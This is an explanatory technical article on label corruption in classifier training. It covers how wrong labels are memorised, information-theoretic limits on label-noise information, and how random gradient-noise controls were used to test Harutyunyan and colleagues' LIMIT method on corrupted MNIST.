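# Noise-injection controls as baselines for robust training under label corruption

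## What is label corruption, and what does a noise-injection control test?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. To train a neural network as a classifier, engineers give it many inputs, each with a label naming its class, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers match the labels. Large sets of labels usually contain mistakes because they come from web searches, the text around an image or crowd workers. Roughly 40% of the labels in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images in 14 classes, are wrong, according to *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020).

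Label corruption, or label noise, means that some training labels are wrong and stay wrong throughout training. Researchers have proposed many methods intended to make a network robust to it, so that the network still classifies new inputs well. A noise-injection control tests whether such a method works by discarding label information in general, correct as well as incorrect. The experimenter replaces the method with random noise added to ordinary training and measures how much of the improvement remains. Unlike the label noise, this injected noise is usually drawn afresh at every step. It is usually added to the gradient, the list of slopes that determines how each weight changes. If the noise does nearly as well as the method, this explanation is probably right.

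### How labels go wrong

Experimenters usually start with clean data and corrupt the labels themselves so that they know which ones are wrong. The simplest method is uniform corruption, which picks examples at random and gives each a different class, also chosen at random. At a corruption rate of 40%, about 400 of 1,000 images of a handwritten 3 get a wrong label, roughly 44 for each of the nine other digits. The remaining 600 or so keep the label 3, which is still by far the most common.

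The stated noise rate can overstate the share of wrong labels, because some papers draw the new label from all the classes, including the true one. With N classes and a nominal rate ρ, the expected share of wrong labels is then ρ(N − 1)/N, so 40% becomes 36% for ten classes (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*). Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that earlier work used both this convention and the one that excludes the true class, and they used both to keep their comparisons fair.

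Pair corruption gives all the mislabelled examples of a class the label of one particular other class. Harutyunyan and colleagues relabelled some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. This mimics the mistakes of labellers who confuse similar things, and it lowers a network's accuracy more than the corruption rate suggests. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Co-teaching* with a five-class example. At 50% uniform corruption, 50% of a class's labels are correct and each wrong class gets 12.5%, a margin of 37.5 points. At 45% pair corruption, 55% are correct and the single wrong class gets 45%, a margin of 10 points. Bai and colleagues saw the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network whose training they stopped early reached 70.8% test accuracy under 50% uniform corruption but only 60.6% under 45% pair corruption.

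In both recipes, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the class. In instance-dependent corruption, it varies with the individual input. For example, a labeller may well mistake a 4 for a 9 if thick strokes close its top, while a cleanly written 4 keeps its label. This example comes from *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026), which creates datasets by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers label the results. Two well-known robust methods failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not under another kind of instance-dependent noise at comparable rates.

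Human mistakes look more like this last type. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human annotations of CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruption at the same rate, and networks memorised the human errors more easily. The paper's explanation is that people mislabel ambiguous images. "Memorisation" is a less exact word for such errors, because it properly means fitting a wrong label that the input does not predict. If labellers call most closed-top 4s a 9, a network can learn the mistake as a rule without memorising anything.

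### Right labels first, wrong labels later

In 2017, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* reported that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. Later work has mostly confirmed this order, and Baygorrea and Gomes give a detailed recent timeline of it. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, for 200 epochs (full passes through the training data), with ten runs at each rate of uniform corruption.

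| Corruption rate | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of the best | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Wrong labels memorised by epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 96.2% |

At the 40% rate, after five epochs, the network had learned the digits well enough to give the true class for 95.7% of the training images whose labels were wrong. With further training, it memorised the wrong labels, a tenth of them by about epoch 12, half by epoch 20 and nine tenths by epoch 45.

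One training run yields two very different scores. Peak accuracy is the best test accuracy during training, and late accuracy is the average test accuracy over the last epochs (Han and colleagues use the last ten). A method that only delays memorisation until after the final epoch would greatly improve late accuracy but barely change peak accuracy. Early stopping, which halts training near the peak, could give much the same benefit, although finding the peak requires some held-out labels or another good stopping rule.

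Networks strongly tend to fit right labels before wrong ones, but there are exceptions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that in modular arithmetic, when every update used the whole training set, the network fitted wrong labels faster than right ones in the first epochs. A similar order appeared on MNIST. Memorising wrong labels also doesn't always hurt accuracy on new data. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on sums with some wrong answers first produced the correct answers even for the mislabelled sums, then memorised the wrong ones, and still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new sums. In such a setting, the model loses little accuracy late in training, so a robust method has little to recover.

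### What a wrong label does to the gradient

A network's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a picture of a cat gives logits of 1.95 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the training label, so the loss is 0.36 if the label is cat and 1.61 if the label is dog.

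The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is the label written as a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere.

- With the right label, cat, y = (1, 0, 0) and p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).
- With the wrong label, dog, y = (0, 1, 0) and p − y = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1).

Training moves the logits against the gradient. The right label raises the cat score a little, while the wrong label lowers it and raises the dog score, with a gradient nearly three times as long (1.07 against 0.37). If the predicted probability of cat rises to 0.98 and the others fall to 0.01 each, the right label's gradient shrinks to a length of 0.02 and the wrong label's grows to 1.39. The two lengths are equal at the start of training, when all probabilities are one third.

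Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain early learning by how much each example contributes to the gradient. At first all examples contribute about equally, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction. Once the network has learned the true classes, the correctly labelled examples contribute almost nothing, and most of the gradient comes from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, under certain conditions on the dimension and spread of the data. Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, describes the same effect in terms of weights. Cross-entropy weights each example by one minus the probability the network gives its training label, so a right label with probability 0.7 gets a weight of 0.3, and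 a wrong label with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. In his MNIST runs with 30% of the labels flipped, the average probability of the flipped label dipped early and then rose for the rest of training.

The gradient's direction matters as well as its length. Suppose the network cannot yet tell one cat picture from another and gives them all the same p. The average gradient over those pictures is p minus the average label. With 40% uniform corruption and three classes, the average label is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the average gradient is zero when p equals those values, and cat is still the most probable class. Under 45% pair corruption, the average gradient is zero at (0.55, 0.45, 0), where cat leads by only 0.1 instead of 0.4. To fit the wrong labels themselves, the network has to memorise, which means finding features that distinguish individual pictures.

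In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled MNIST image, and plain training still reached over 90% test accuracy. In their analysis, the wrong labels roughly average out. However, they kept the number of correct labels fixed while adding the wrong ones, and the result depended on having enough correct labels.

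### Two explanations of one gain

A new method may beat plain cross-entropy training on corrupted data because it is selective, meaning that it reduces the influence of wrong labels more than that of correct ones. Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, aims to do this by training two networks side by side. Each network selects examples on which its own loss is small, because their labels are likely to be correct, and the other network learns from them. Many loss-based defences, which replace or correct the loss function, have the same aim.

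Alternatively, the method may make all labels harder to fit, delaying memorisation without distinguishing correct labels from wrong ones. Ordinary regularisation, which restrains a network from fitting its training data too closely, can behave like this. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong, so a network that had learned only to recognise the digits would match about 20% of the training labels. With dropout (randomly switching off units) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the match soon rose past 20% because the network was still memorising wrong labels, though more slowly.

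Random noise separates the two explanations because the experimenter draws it without checking whether a label is right. In the cat example, the noisy gradient is p − y plus a random vector, which comes from the same distribution whether the label is cat or dog. If the method only makes labels harder to fit, noise of a suitable strength should reproduce most of its gain. The improvement should appear mainly in late accuracy, and the memorisation curve should shift to later epochs. If the method is selective, noise should produce a much smaller gain. The method may also raise peak accuracy, since the network can keep learning from right labels after the wrong ones have lost their influence. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran a control of this kind against their own method, LIMIT.

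Noise applied to all labels alike can still have a selective effect. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* found that some regularisation hinders memorisation while preserving the network's ability to learn from real data. In a theoretical analysis, *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) showed that randomly flipping labels during training kept the memorisation of noise within a constant range while the learning of the true signal continued to grow. If a noise control reproduces much of a method's gain, the method's own mechanism for distinguishing labels was therefore not necessary for that part of the gain, though the network may still have learned selectively.

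### The share of gain reproduced

A simple ratio puts the comparison in one number:

share of gain reproduced = (control − baseline) / (method − baseline)

Each term is a test accuracy, and the baseline is plain training with neither the method nor the noise. In an invented example, late accuracy is 60% for plain training, 80% for the robust method and 74% for the noise control. The control gains 14 points and the method gains 20, so the share is 14/20, or 70%. In the same runs, peak accuracy is 82% for plain training, 86% for the method and 82.5% for the control, so the share is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. Both shares are worth reporting because noise alone was enough for most of the late gain, but most of the smaller gain at the peak required something else.

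The share falls below zero when noise injection does worse than plain training, and exceeds 100% when noise injection beats the method. The share also becomes unreliable when the method's gain is small. If the method adds one point and the control's accuracy varies by half a point from run to run, that variation alone moves the share by 50 percentage points.

A noise-injection control tests why a method works, which a comparison with competing methods does not show. Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with five other methods and with standard training. On MNIST with 45% pair corruption, Co-teaching averaged 87.6% accuracy over the last ten epochs, the best of the other five 80.9%, and standard training 56.5%. That ranking may be all an engineer needs to choose a classifier, but it doesn't show how much of the 31-point gain over standard training came from picking the right examples and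 how much from training on fewer of them. A control keeps one side effect of the method and removes the component thought to produce the gain, much as a placebo keeps the pill and removes the drug. The control doesn't have to outperform the method, but the experimenter has to tune its noise as carefully as the method. Noise that is too weak or too strong lowers the share of the gain that the control reproduces, which makes selection look more important than it is.

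## Why could throwing away label information help at all?

Throwing away label information can help a classifier because some of the information in corrupted labels is useless for classifying new inputs. Once a network can recognise a handwritten 3, the correct label on one more image of a 3 adds very little information. A wrong label on that image, such as 7, adds information about that image alone, and storing it only helps the network repeat the mistake. Information theory provides a way to measure how much of this useless information a network has stored.

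### Measuring label information

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from ten equally likely classes has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rare outcomes carry more, and entropy is the average over all outcomes. Mutual information, written I(a; b), is the average number of bits by which learning a reduces uncertainty about b.

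Suppose uniform corruption has changed 40% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits. Someone who recognises every digit still can't be sure of the label on a given image of a 3. It is 3 with probability 0.6 and each of the other nine digits with probability 0.044, which gives an entropy of 2.24 bits. This remaining uncertainty is H(y | x), the entropy of the training labels y given the inputs x. If the same person could also examine the trained weights w, some of the uncertainty might disappear. The part that disappears is the label-noise information:

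I(w; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, w)

This measure is how much information the trained weights contain about the training labels beyond what the inputs provide. Harutyunyan and colleagues took it from a 2018 paper by Achille and Soatto.

The definition treats the true relation between inputs and labels as known, so learning that relation adds no label-noise information, I(w; y | x). If every label were correct and every image clear, H(y | x) would be zero, and so would I(w; y | x) for any network, even one that recognised all ten digits. I(w; y | x) rises only when the weights contain information about which images received which unpredictable labels.

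Wrong labels account for most of these bits. In the 40% example, a right label has probability 0.6 and carries 0.74 bits, while a wrong one has probability 0.044 and carries 4.49 bits. Averaged over the dataset, right labels contribute 0.44 of the 2.24 bits per image and wrong labels 1.80. Because a wrong label takes about six times as many bits to store as a right one, a limit on label information can mainly affect wrong labels even if it treats all labels alike. This advantage is much smaller under pair corruption, where at a rate of 45% a right label carries 0.86 bits and a wrong one 1.15. These figures are calculated from the definition of entropy. Harutyunyan and colleagues note only that H(y | x) is much smaller under pair corruption.

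They also describe I(w; y | x) as hard to compute or even approximate for a real network. Baygorrea and Gomes measured an easier quantity, how much the network's predictions reveal about the training labels once the true class is known. Predictions come from the weights, so they can't reveal more than the weights do. In the MNIST runs with 40% corruption, this information was still below a tenth of its maximum of 2.24 bits per image when test accuracy peaked around epoch 5. It passed half the maximum at about epoch 23 and ended at 2.13 bits. They also assigned fresh wrong labels to the test images, and there the information stayed close to zero because those labels weren't used in training.

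### Why cross-entropy rewards memorisation

Minimising cross-entropy pushes label-noise information up. Harutyunyan and colleagues show this by splitting the expected cross-entropy on the training set into three parts:

expected cross-entropy = H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) + mismatch

The entropy H(y | x) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The mismatch measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the actual label probabilities. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. Label-noise information is subtracted, so a network that stores more of it can reach a lower loss.

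In the 40% example, a network that has learned the digits and the corruption rate but no individual labels gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and every other class 0.044. Its mismatch and its label-noise information are both zero, and its average loss is 2.24 bits per image, or 1.55 in the natural-log units that training code ordinarily uses. Getting better at recognising digits cannot reduce the loss further. A network that memorises every label reduces the loss to zero by storing all 2.24 bits per image.

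The published equation needs one correction to fit this example. It defines the mismatch with p(y | x), the label probabilities given only the inputs, but its two sides are equal only if those probabilities are also conditioned on the weights. Otherwise, a network that had memorised everything would have an infinite mismatch and a loss of zero.

The network of Baygorrea and Gomes has more than enough storage for memorising. Storing 2.24 bits for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images takes about 134,000 bits. The network's 669,706 weights take up more than 21 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight.

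Harutyunyan and colleagues limit the label information in the gradients. Their method, LIMIT, updates the classifier with gradients that another network predicts without access to the labels. They also consider adding I(w; y | x) to the loss, which would cancel the reward for memorising, but find this impractical because the quantity is hard to compute and depends on the whole training procedure, not just on one set of weights.

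### How a limit on information forces training errors

A network with little label-noise information has to disagree with many corrupted training labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove this with Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty about something to errors in guessing it. Suppose someone has a training image and the weights, and so can compute the network's prediction. To find the label, this person has to learn whether the prediction matches it and, if not, which of the other k − 1 classes it is. The remaining uncertainty about the label is therefore at most H(e) + P(e = 1) log₂(k − 1), where e is 1 for an error and 0 for a match. Adding this up over all the training examples and substituting H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) for the total uncertainty gives

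expected number of training errors ≥ [H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) − Σ H(eᵢ)] / log₂(k − 1)

An error here means any disagreement with the training label, even when that label is wrong.

Their example is MNIST with 80% uniform corruption. Each label has 3.258 bits of entropy given its image, and log₂ 9 is 3.170. With zero label-noise information, the lowest error rate that satisfies the inequality is 80%, since H(e) is then 0.722 bits and (3.258 − 0.722)/3.170 = 0.80. A network that only recognises the digits has this error rate. If the weights hold one bit of label-noise information per image, the lowest rate falls to 40.5%, since H(e) is then 0.974 bits and (3.258 − 1 − 0.974)/3.170 = 0.405. With two bits, it is about 18%.

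The bound is exact for uniform corruption and zero information, but it is loose for uneven corruption. Under 45% pair corruption with ten classes, a network without label-noise information gets at least 45% of the labels wrong, while the bound guarantees only about 13%.

Baygorrea and Gomes derived a similar bound for their measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The measured information averaged only 0.02 to 0.03 above what the accuracies on right and wrong training labels implied. An experimenter who knows which labels are wrong can therefore track memorisation almost as well from those two accuracies as from an estimate of the information.

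### How much information a noisy gradient lets through

A noise-injection control leaves the loss alone and hides label information in the gradient. The labels influence the weights only through the gradients, so the trained weights can't reveal more about the labels than the whole sequence of gradients does. Harutyunyan and colleagues write this as a sum over training steps t:

I(w; y | x) ≤ Σₜ I(gₜ; y | x, earlier gradients)

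We need to consider only the gradient with respect to the logits, because the label affects the gradients of earlier layers only through this gradient.

Suppose each update uses g = μ + ε. Here μ is the gradient without noise, a list of d numbers, and ε adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of them. If the squared length of μ is at most L² on average, the squared length of g is at most L² + dσ² on average. Among all random vectors with that average squared length, a Gaussian one has the highest entropy, (d/2) log₂(2πe(σ² + L²/d)). The noise alone has an entropy of (d/2) log₂(2πeσ²). The label can contribute at most the difference between them:

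I(gₜ; y | x, earlier gradients) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + L²/(dσ²))

For cross-entropy, μ is p − y. Its squared length is at most 2, which it reaches when the network is certain of a class other than the label. With ten classes, the limit becomes 5 log₂(1 + 0.2/σ²) bits. The values below are calculated from this formula and do not appear in the paper by Harutyunyan and colleagues. The last column shows how often an ideal observer who knows p would guess the label correctly from one noisy gradient, when all ten labels are equally likely beforehand.

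| Noise σ | Limit per example and step | Correct guesses from one noisy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0 bits | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 bits | 94% |
| 1 | 1.3 bits | 34% |
| 3 | 0.16 bits | 16% |

A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. The limit of 8.4 bits at σ = 0.3 therefore has no effect, and the observer can nearly always read the label from the gradient. At σ = 1, the limit restricts the information, but the noise has a typical length of 3.2, more than twice the length of the longest possible gradient.

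The limit is also higher than it needs to be. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that p adds no label information of its own, since the inputs and the earlier updates already determine it. Only y is uncertain, and its squared length is 1, which lowers the limit to 5.4 bits at σ = 0.3 and 0.7 bits at σ = 1. The limit at σ = 0.3 is still too high to restrict anything.

Adding random noise to the weights can also only reduce the information they contain about the labels. *Artificial Neural Variability for Deep Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain why such noise should reduce memorisation, but the argument doesn't show by how much.

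### Why fresh noise averages out

These limits apply to a single step, but training uses each image many times. Over 200 epochs at σ = 1, the limits of 1.3 bits add up to 263 bits per image, about 80 times the entropy of the label, so the theory doesn't restrict how much label information the model can receive over a whole run.

This is because the label stays the same at every visit while the noise changes. The cat picture labelled dog has a gradient of (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), with a length of 1.07. Noise with σ = 1 on three logits has a typical length of 1.73, enough to outweigh the gradient on one visit. If p stayed the same for 100 visits, the gradients would add up to (70, −80, 10), with a length of 107, but the noise would add up to a typical length of only 17 because its random draws largely cancel. In general, with p fixed, the label's contribution grows in proportion to the number of visits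 T, and the noise grows in proportion to √T.

An ideal observer learns as much from T visits as from one visit with σ divided by √T. Eleven visits at σ = 1 therefore reveal about as much as one visit at σ = 0.3, enough to identify the label 94% of the time. Correct labels emerge from the noise in the same way. With the label cat, 100 visits would add up to a length of 37, again well above the noise.

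In real training, p changes as the network learns, and the network doesn't keep a record of every gradient. The calculation shows what the gradients contain, but what the network stores also depends on the learning rate, the architecture and the length of training. Still, the calculation suggests that fresh noise is more likely to delay memorisation than to prevent it, so a noise control may look better in a short run than in a long one. A method that guarantees a limit for the whole run, such as label differential privacy, has to account for every use of a label, or randomise each label once and reuse the result.

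Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and fresh random labels in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also gave each photograph one of 100,000 random labels and trained an extra output layer, the random-label head, to predict it from the network's internal features. When the random labels stayed fixed, the head predicted about 70% of them correctly by the end of training, although the network itself had trained only on the real classes. When they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, the head's accuracy stayed near chance, about 1 in 100,000.

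Under some conditions, theory does limit the gap between training and test loss for a run of any length. In *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Huh and Rebeschini (2023) study training that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the labels at every step. They prove a bound on the gap that eventually stops growing with the number of steps. In their setting, two runs whose training sets differ in one example move back towards each other, so the influence of any single label fades. However, the proof requires squared loss and a condition on the gradients that in effect leaves the loss with only one minimum. The result therefore has little bearing on networks with enough spare capacity to memorise their labels, which usually have many minima.

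### When less memorisation helps and when it hurts

Having little information about label noise in its weights doesn't make a network accurate. An untrained network has none, because its weights don't depend on the labels, and it classifies at chance. It also easily satisfies the bound on training errors, since with ten balanced classes it gets about 90% of the training labels wrong.

The same gap appears in the theory that connects information with test performance. Harutyunyan and colleagues use a 2017 result by Xu and Raginsky. For error rates, it limits the expected difference between training and test error to √(I/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples and I is the total information the weights hold about the training set, measured with natural logarithms. If the weights hold 2.24 bits of label noise per example, this limit is at least 0.88, however large the dataset is. With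 0.01 bits per example and no information about the inputs, it would be 0.06. But a small difference is not useful if both errors are high, as they are for an untrained network. In his doctoral thesis, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (2023), Harutyunyan also calls the bound vacuous in realistic settings and useful only for qualitative insight.

Some wrong labels are useful. Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST training image a random wrong label, so each label named a digit that the image did not show. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the correct digit. Its predictions still carried information about the true class, and discarding the labels would have lost that information.

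Becker and colleagues tested directly whether less memorisation improves generalisation. They turned the random-label head into a penalty that changes the network's features whenever the head can predict the random labels from them. The penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance at high strengths on the full ImageNet set, and test accuracy rose by up to 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The same penalty brought no improvement with reshuffled random labels, so the gain did not come from another effect of the extra loss.

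The penalty also suppressed memorisation on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, but even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Results were similar for two kinds of network. The penalty did not help on small subsets of ImageNet either, although networks memorised more there than on the full set.

Becker and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters. With many photographs of a class, a network that can't memorise has to find what they have in common. With few, the features they share may be accidents of the sample, and a new image may resemble one memorised example more than it fits any general rule. In support of this, suppressing memorisation on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few photographs left the network unable to recognise those classes. CIFAR-100's test set also contains near-duplicates of training images, so memorisation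 helps there, and the penalty did less harm on a version without them. Harutyunyan's thesis similarly reports that removing highly memorised examples from a training set substantially lowered test accuracy.

The head measures how well the features identify individual images, which is only an indirect sign of label-noise information. It also measures only the layer it is attached to. When Becker and colleagues penalised the last of the transformer's twelve layers, memorisation moved to earlier layers. When they penalised all twelve, memorisation fell throughout the network, but test accuracy did not improve.

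The evidence is clearest for wrong labels. When Becker and colleagues corrupted 10% to 40% of the ImageNet labels, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially. In the 10% case, accuracy on the wrong training labels fell while accuracy on the right ones stayed high, even when the penalty was strong. The penalty used only the random labels, so it could not have picked out the mistakes. It made individual images harder to memorise, and that alone reduced accuracy on the wrong labels far more than on the right ones.

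## What happened when random gradient noise was used as a control?

In the clearest published test of this kind, random gradient noise did not reproduce the robust method's gain. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran the test in 2020 on their own method, LIMIT. With 80% of the MNIST training labels wrong, test accuracy was 87.2% for plain cross-entropy training, 97.7% for the best version of LIMIT, and only 85.3% and 74.5% for two noise controls. Harutyunyan's thesis reports the same figures and conclusion. The result is good evidence that noise is not what makes LIMIT work. It is weaker evidence about noise in general, because neither the paper nor the thesis reports how strong the noise in the controls was.

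### How LIMIT trains a classifier

LIMIT trains two networks side by side, a classifier and an auxiliary network that tries to predict the classifier's gradient without seeing the label. Each training step has four parts:

1. The classifier looks at an image and computes its class probabilities, p.
2. The auxiliary network looks at the same image and computes class probabilities of its own, r. The predicted gradient with respect to the logits is p − r.
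3. The classifier changes its weights according to p − r. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for passing a gradient back through a network, carries it from the logits to the earlier layers.
4. The auxiliary network changes its own weights to bring p − r closer to the true gradient, p − y. Only this step uses the label y.

In the earlier example, the cat picture is wrongly labelled dog and p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Plain training would use the gradient (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), which pushes the classifier towards dog. If the auxiliary network has learned to recognise cats and outputs r = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the classifier receives the gradient (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05), which raises the cat score.

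Since p − r is the cross-entropy gradient for a label of r, the classifier in effect trains on the auxiliary network's predictions as labels. The auxiliary network learns to predict the training labels, y, because the gap between the predicted and the true gradient is y − r. If it memorises the wrong labels, r equals y and the classifier trains on them too.

Harutyunyan and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising large predicted gradients. They add the squared length of p − r, multiplied by a constant β, to the auxiliary network's loss. In the cat example, this squared length is 1.14 if the network memorises the label dog and 0.065 if it predicts cat as above. Predicting cat also adds the squared length of y − r, which is 1.72, to the loss because it disagrees with the label. Memorising dog still gives the lower loss when β = 1 (1.14 against 1.78), but predicting cat gives a much lower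 loss when β = 10 (2.4 against 11.4). If the label were cat, fitting it perfectly would give a squared length of p − r of only 0.14. Once the classifier has learned the true classes, the penalty is therefore much larger for fitting wrong labels than right ones, although neither network is told which labels are wrong.

The auxiliary network has two versions. One learns by reducing the squared error of its prediction, which corresponds to a Gaussian distribution around the predicted gradient. The other reduces the absolute error, which corresponds to a Laplace distribution, with a sharper peak and more extreme values than a Gaussian. In both versions, the classifier can use either the predicted gradient itself or a random draw from the distribution around it, an option Harutyunyan and colleagues call sampling.

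In another, milder design, the classifier kept its real gradient but was penalized if the auxiliary network could not predict that gradient. This design reached 89.3% on MNIST at 80% corruption, only two points above plain training. Harutyunyan explains that the penalty could affect the classifier only through the size of the features entering its last layer.

### Two controls that keep only the noise

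When LIMIT uses sampling, it trains the classifier on noisy gradients, so the noise might have produced some or all of the gain. To test this, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained two more classifiers with ordinary cross-entropy and added random noise to the gradient with respect to the logits. One control used Gaussian noise and the other used Laplace noise, matching the two versions of LIMIT. Both used the real labels and had no auxiliary network. The researchers said they wanted to show that LIMIT does more than reduce the information in gradients through noise.

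They corrupted MNIST labels uniformly at rates of 0%, 50%, 80% and 89%, and trained on 1,000, 10,000 or all 48,000 training images. The other 12,000 images, with labels corrupted at the same rate, formed a validation set for choosing between models. Every classifier was a small convolutional network. Training lasted up to 400 epochs and stopped early if validation accuracy had not improved for 100 epochs. They repeated each run on five random training-validation splits and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

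The table gives the results for the full training set, in per cent, with standard deviations over the five splits. The last row shows the best LIMIT version at each corruption rate.

| Method | 0% wrong | 50% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 99.2 ± 0.0 | 97.2 ± 0.2 | 87.2 ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian control | 97.1 ± 0.5 | 97.4 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 8.3 |
| Laplace control | 96.7 ± 0.7 | 97.6 ± 0.1 | 74.5 ± 19.1 |
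| LIMIT, Gaussian, with sampling | 99.3 ± 0.0 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 93.4 ± 0.5 |
| Best LIMIT version | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.7 |

At 89% corruption, the comparison is uninformative because the labels carry almost no information about the true digit. An image keeps its true label 11% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels 9.9% of the time. Plain training scored 13.2%, the Gaussian control 11.1%, the Laplace control 14.1%, and the Gaussian version of LIMIT with sampling 13.1%, while guessing would score about 10%.

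### How much of the gain did noise reproduce?

Random gradient noise reproduced a low or negative share of the gain in every case, calculated from the published accuracies. The gain in the third column is the difference in accuracy between the best LIMIT version and plain training.

| Wrong labels | Training images | LIMIT's gain | Gaussian share | Laplace share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 16.9 points | −8% | −30% |
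| 50% | 10,000 | 4.6 points | −17% | −24% |
| 50% | 48,000 | 1.8 points | 11% | 22% |
| 80% | 48,000 | 10.5 points | −18% | −121% |

The two positive shares come from the smallest gain, so they are the least reliable. At 50% corruption, the Gaussian control's standard deviation of 0.5 points equals 28 percentage points of the share.

The negative shares at 80% are also less certain than they look, because the controls varied so much between splits. The published table does not list individual results, but a hypothetical set of four runs at 89% and one at 70.5% would produce the Gaussian control's mean of 85.3 and deviation of 8.3. In that case, noise would usually have helped a little, with a share of about 17%, and one bad run would have hidden the gain. Similarly, four runs at 83% and one at 40.5% would nearly match the Laplace control's figures. Extreme values in the noise may have caused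 such failures. At equal variance, a Laplace draw is more than four standard deviations from zero about once in 290 draws, and a Gaussian draw only about once in 16,000.

Even with these doubts, noise clearly did worse than LIMIT. With 10,000 training images and 80% wrong labels, plain training reached 69.9% accuracy, the Gaussian control 51.9% and the Laplace control 53.1%. The Gaussian version of LIMIT with sampling, the closest match to the Gaussian control, reached 80.6%. This gap of almost 29 points is much larger than the variation between splits, which was 10.5 points for the control and 2.8 for LIMIT.

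Harutyunyan and colleagues kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, which applied a form of early stopping to every method. The accuracies in the table are therefore closer to peak than to late accuracy. The 87.2% for plain training is consistent with this, since it is close to the peak that Baygorrea and Gomes measured at the same corruption rate and far above their late accuracy. If noise only delayed memorisation, and so slowed the fall in accuracy after the peak, it could have greatly improved late accuracy without changing anything in the table. The experiment therefore shows that noise adds little once early stopping is in place, but it doesn't show how well noise would protect a network that trains to the end.

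### Switching off LIMIT's own noise

Besides adding noise to plain training, Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the noise from LIMIT. They switched off sampling, so the classifier trained on the predicted gradient itself. If noise had produced LIMIT's gain, this change should have made LIMIT much worse.

Sampling hardly changed accuracy. In twelve comparisons, covering 0% and 50% corruption, three training set sizes and two versions of LIMIT, scores with and without sampling differed by at most half a point. With 1,000 training images and 50% wrong labels, for example, the Gaussian version scored 82.8% with sampling and 83.3% without, and the Laplace version scored 88.7% and 88.2%. Training was also faster without sampling, and the authors made this their main method for the later experiments.

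Removing sampling from LIMIT is a more convincing test than the two external controls because it doesn't depend on choosing the right amount of noise. Without sampling, LIMIT has no injected noise and still produces the full gain. The theoretical bound on gradient information doesn't apply to this version, because the bound relies on noise in the gradient and becomes infinite without it. The bound motivated the penalty on large gradients, but it can't explain why the final method works.

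Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained LIMIT without sampling at 80% corruption, using several values of the penalty weight β. Larger values reduced overfitting on the training set and usually improved test accuracy. The penalty, which restricts the gradients the auxiliary network can supply to the classifier, therefore contributes to the result, while the random sampling does not.

### What else could produce LIMIT's gain?

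Ruling out noise doesn't show which component of LIMIT is responsible. One candidate is the loss that trains the auxiliary network. The Laplace version uses mean absolute error (MAE), which sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. MAE is a well-known loss-based defence, and Harutyunyan suggests its robustness is why the Laplace version usually did better than the Gaussian one.

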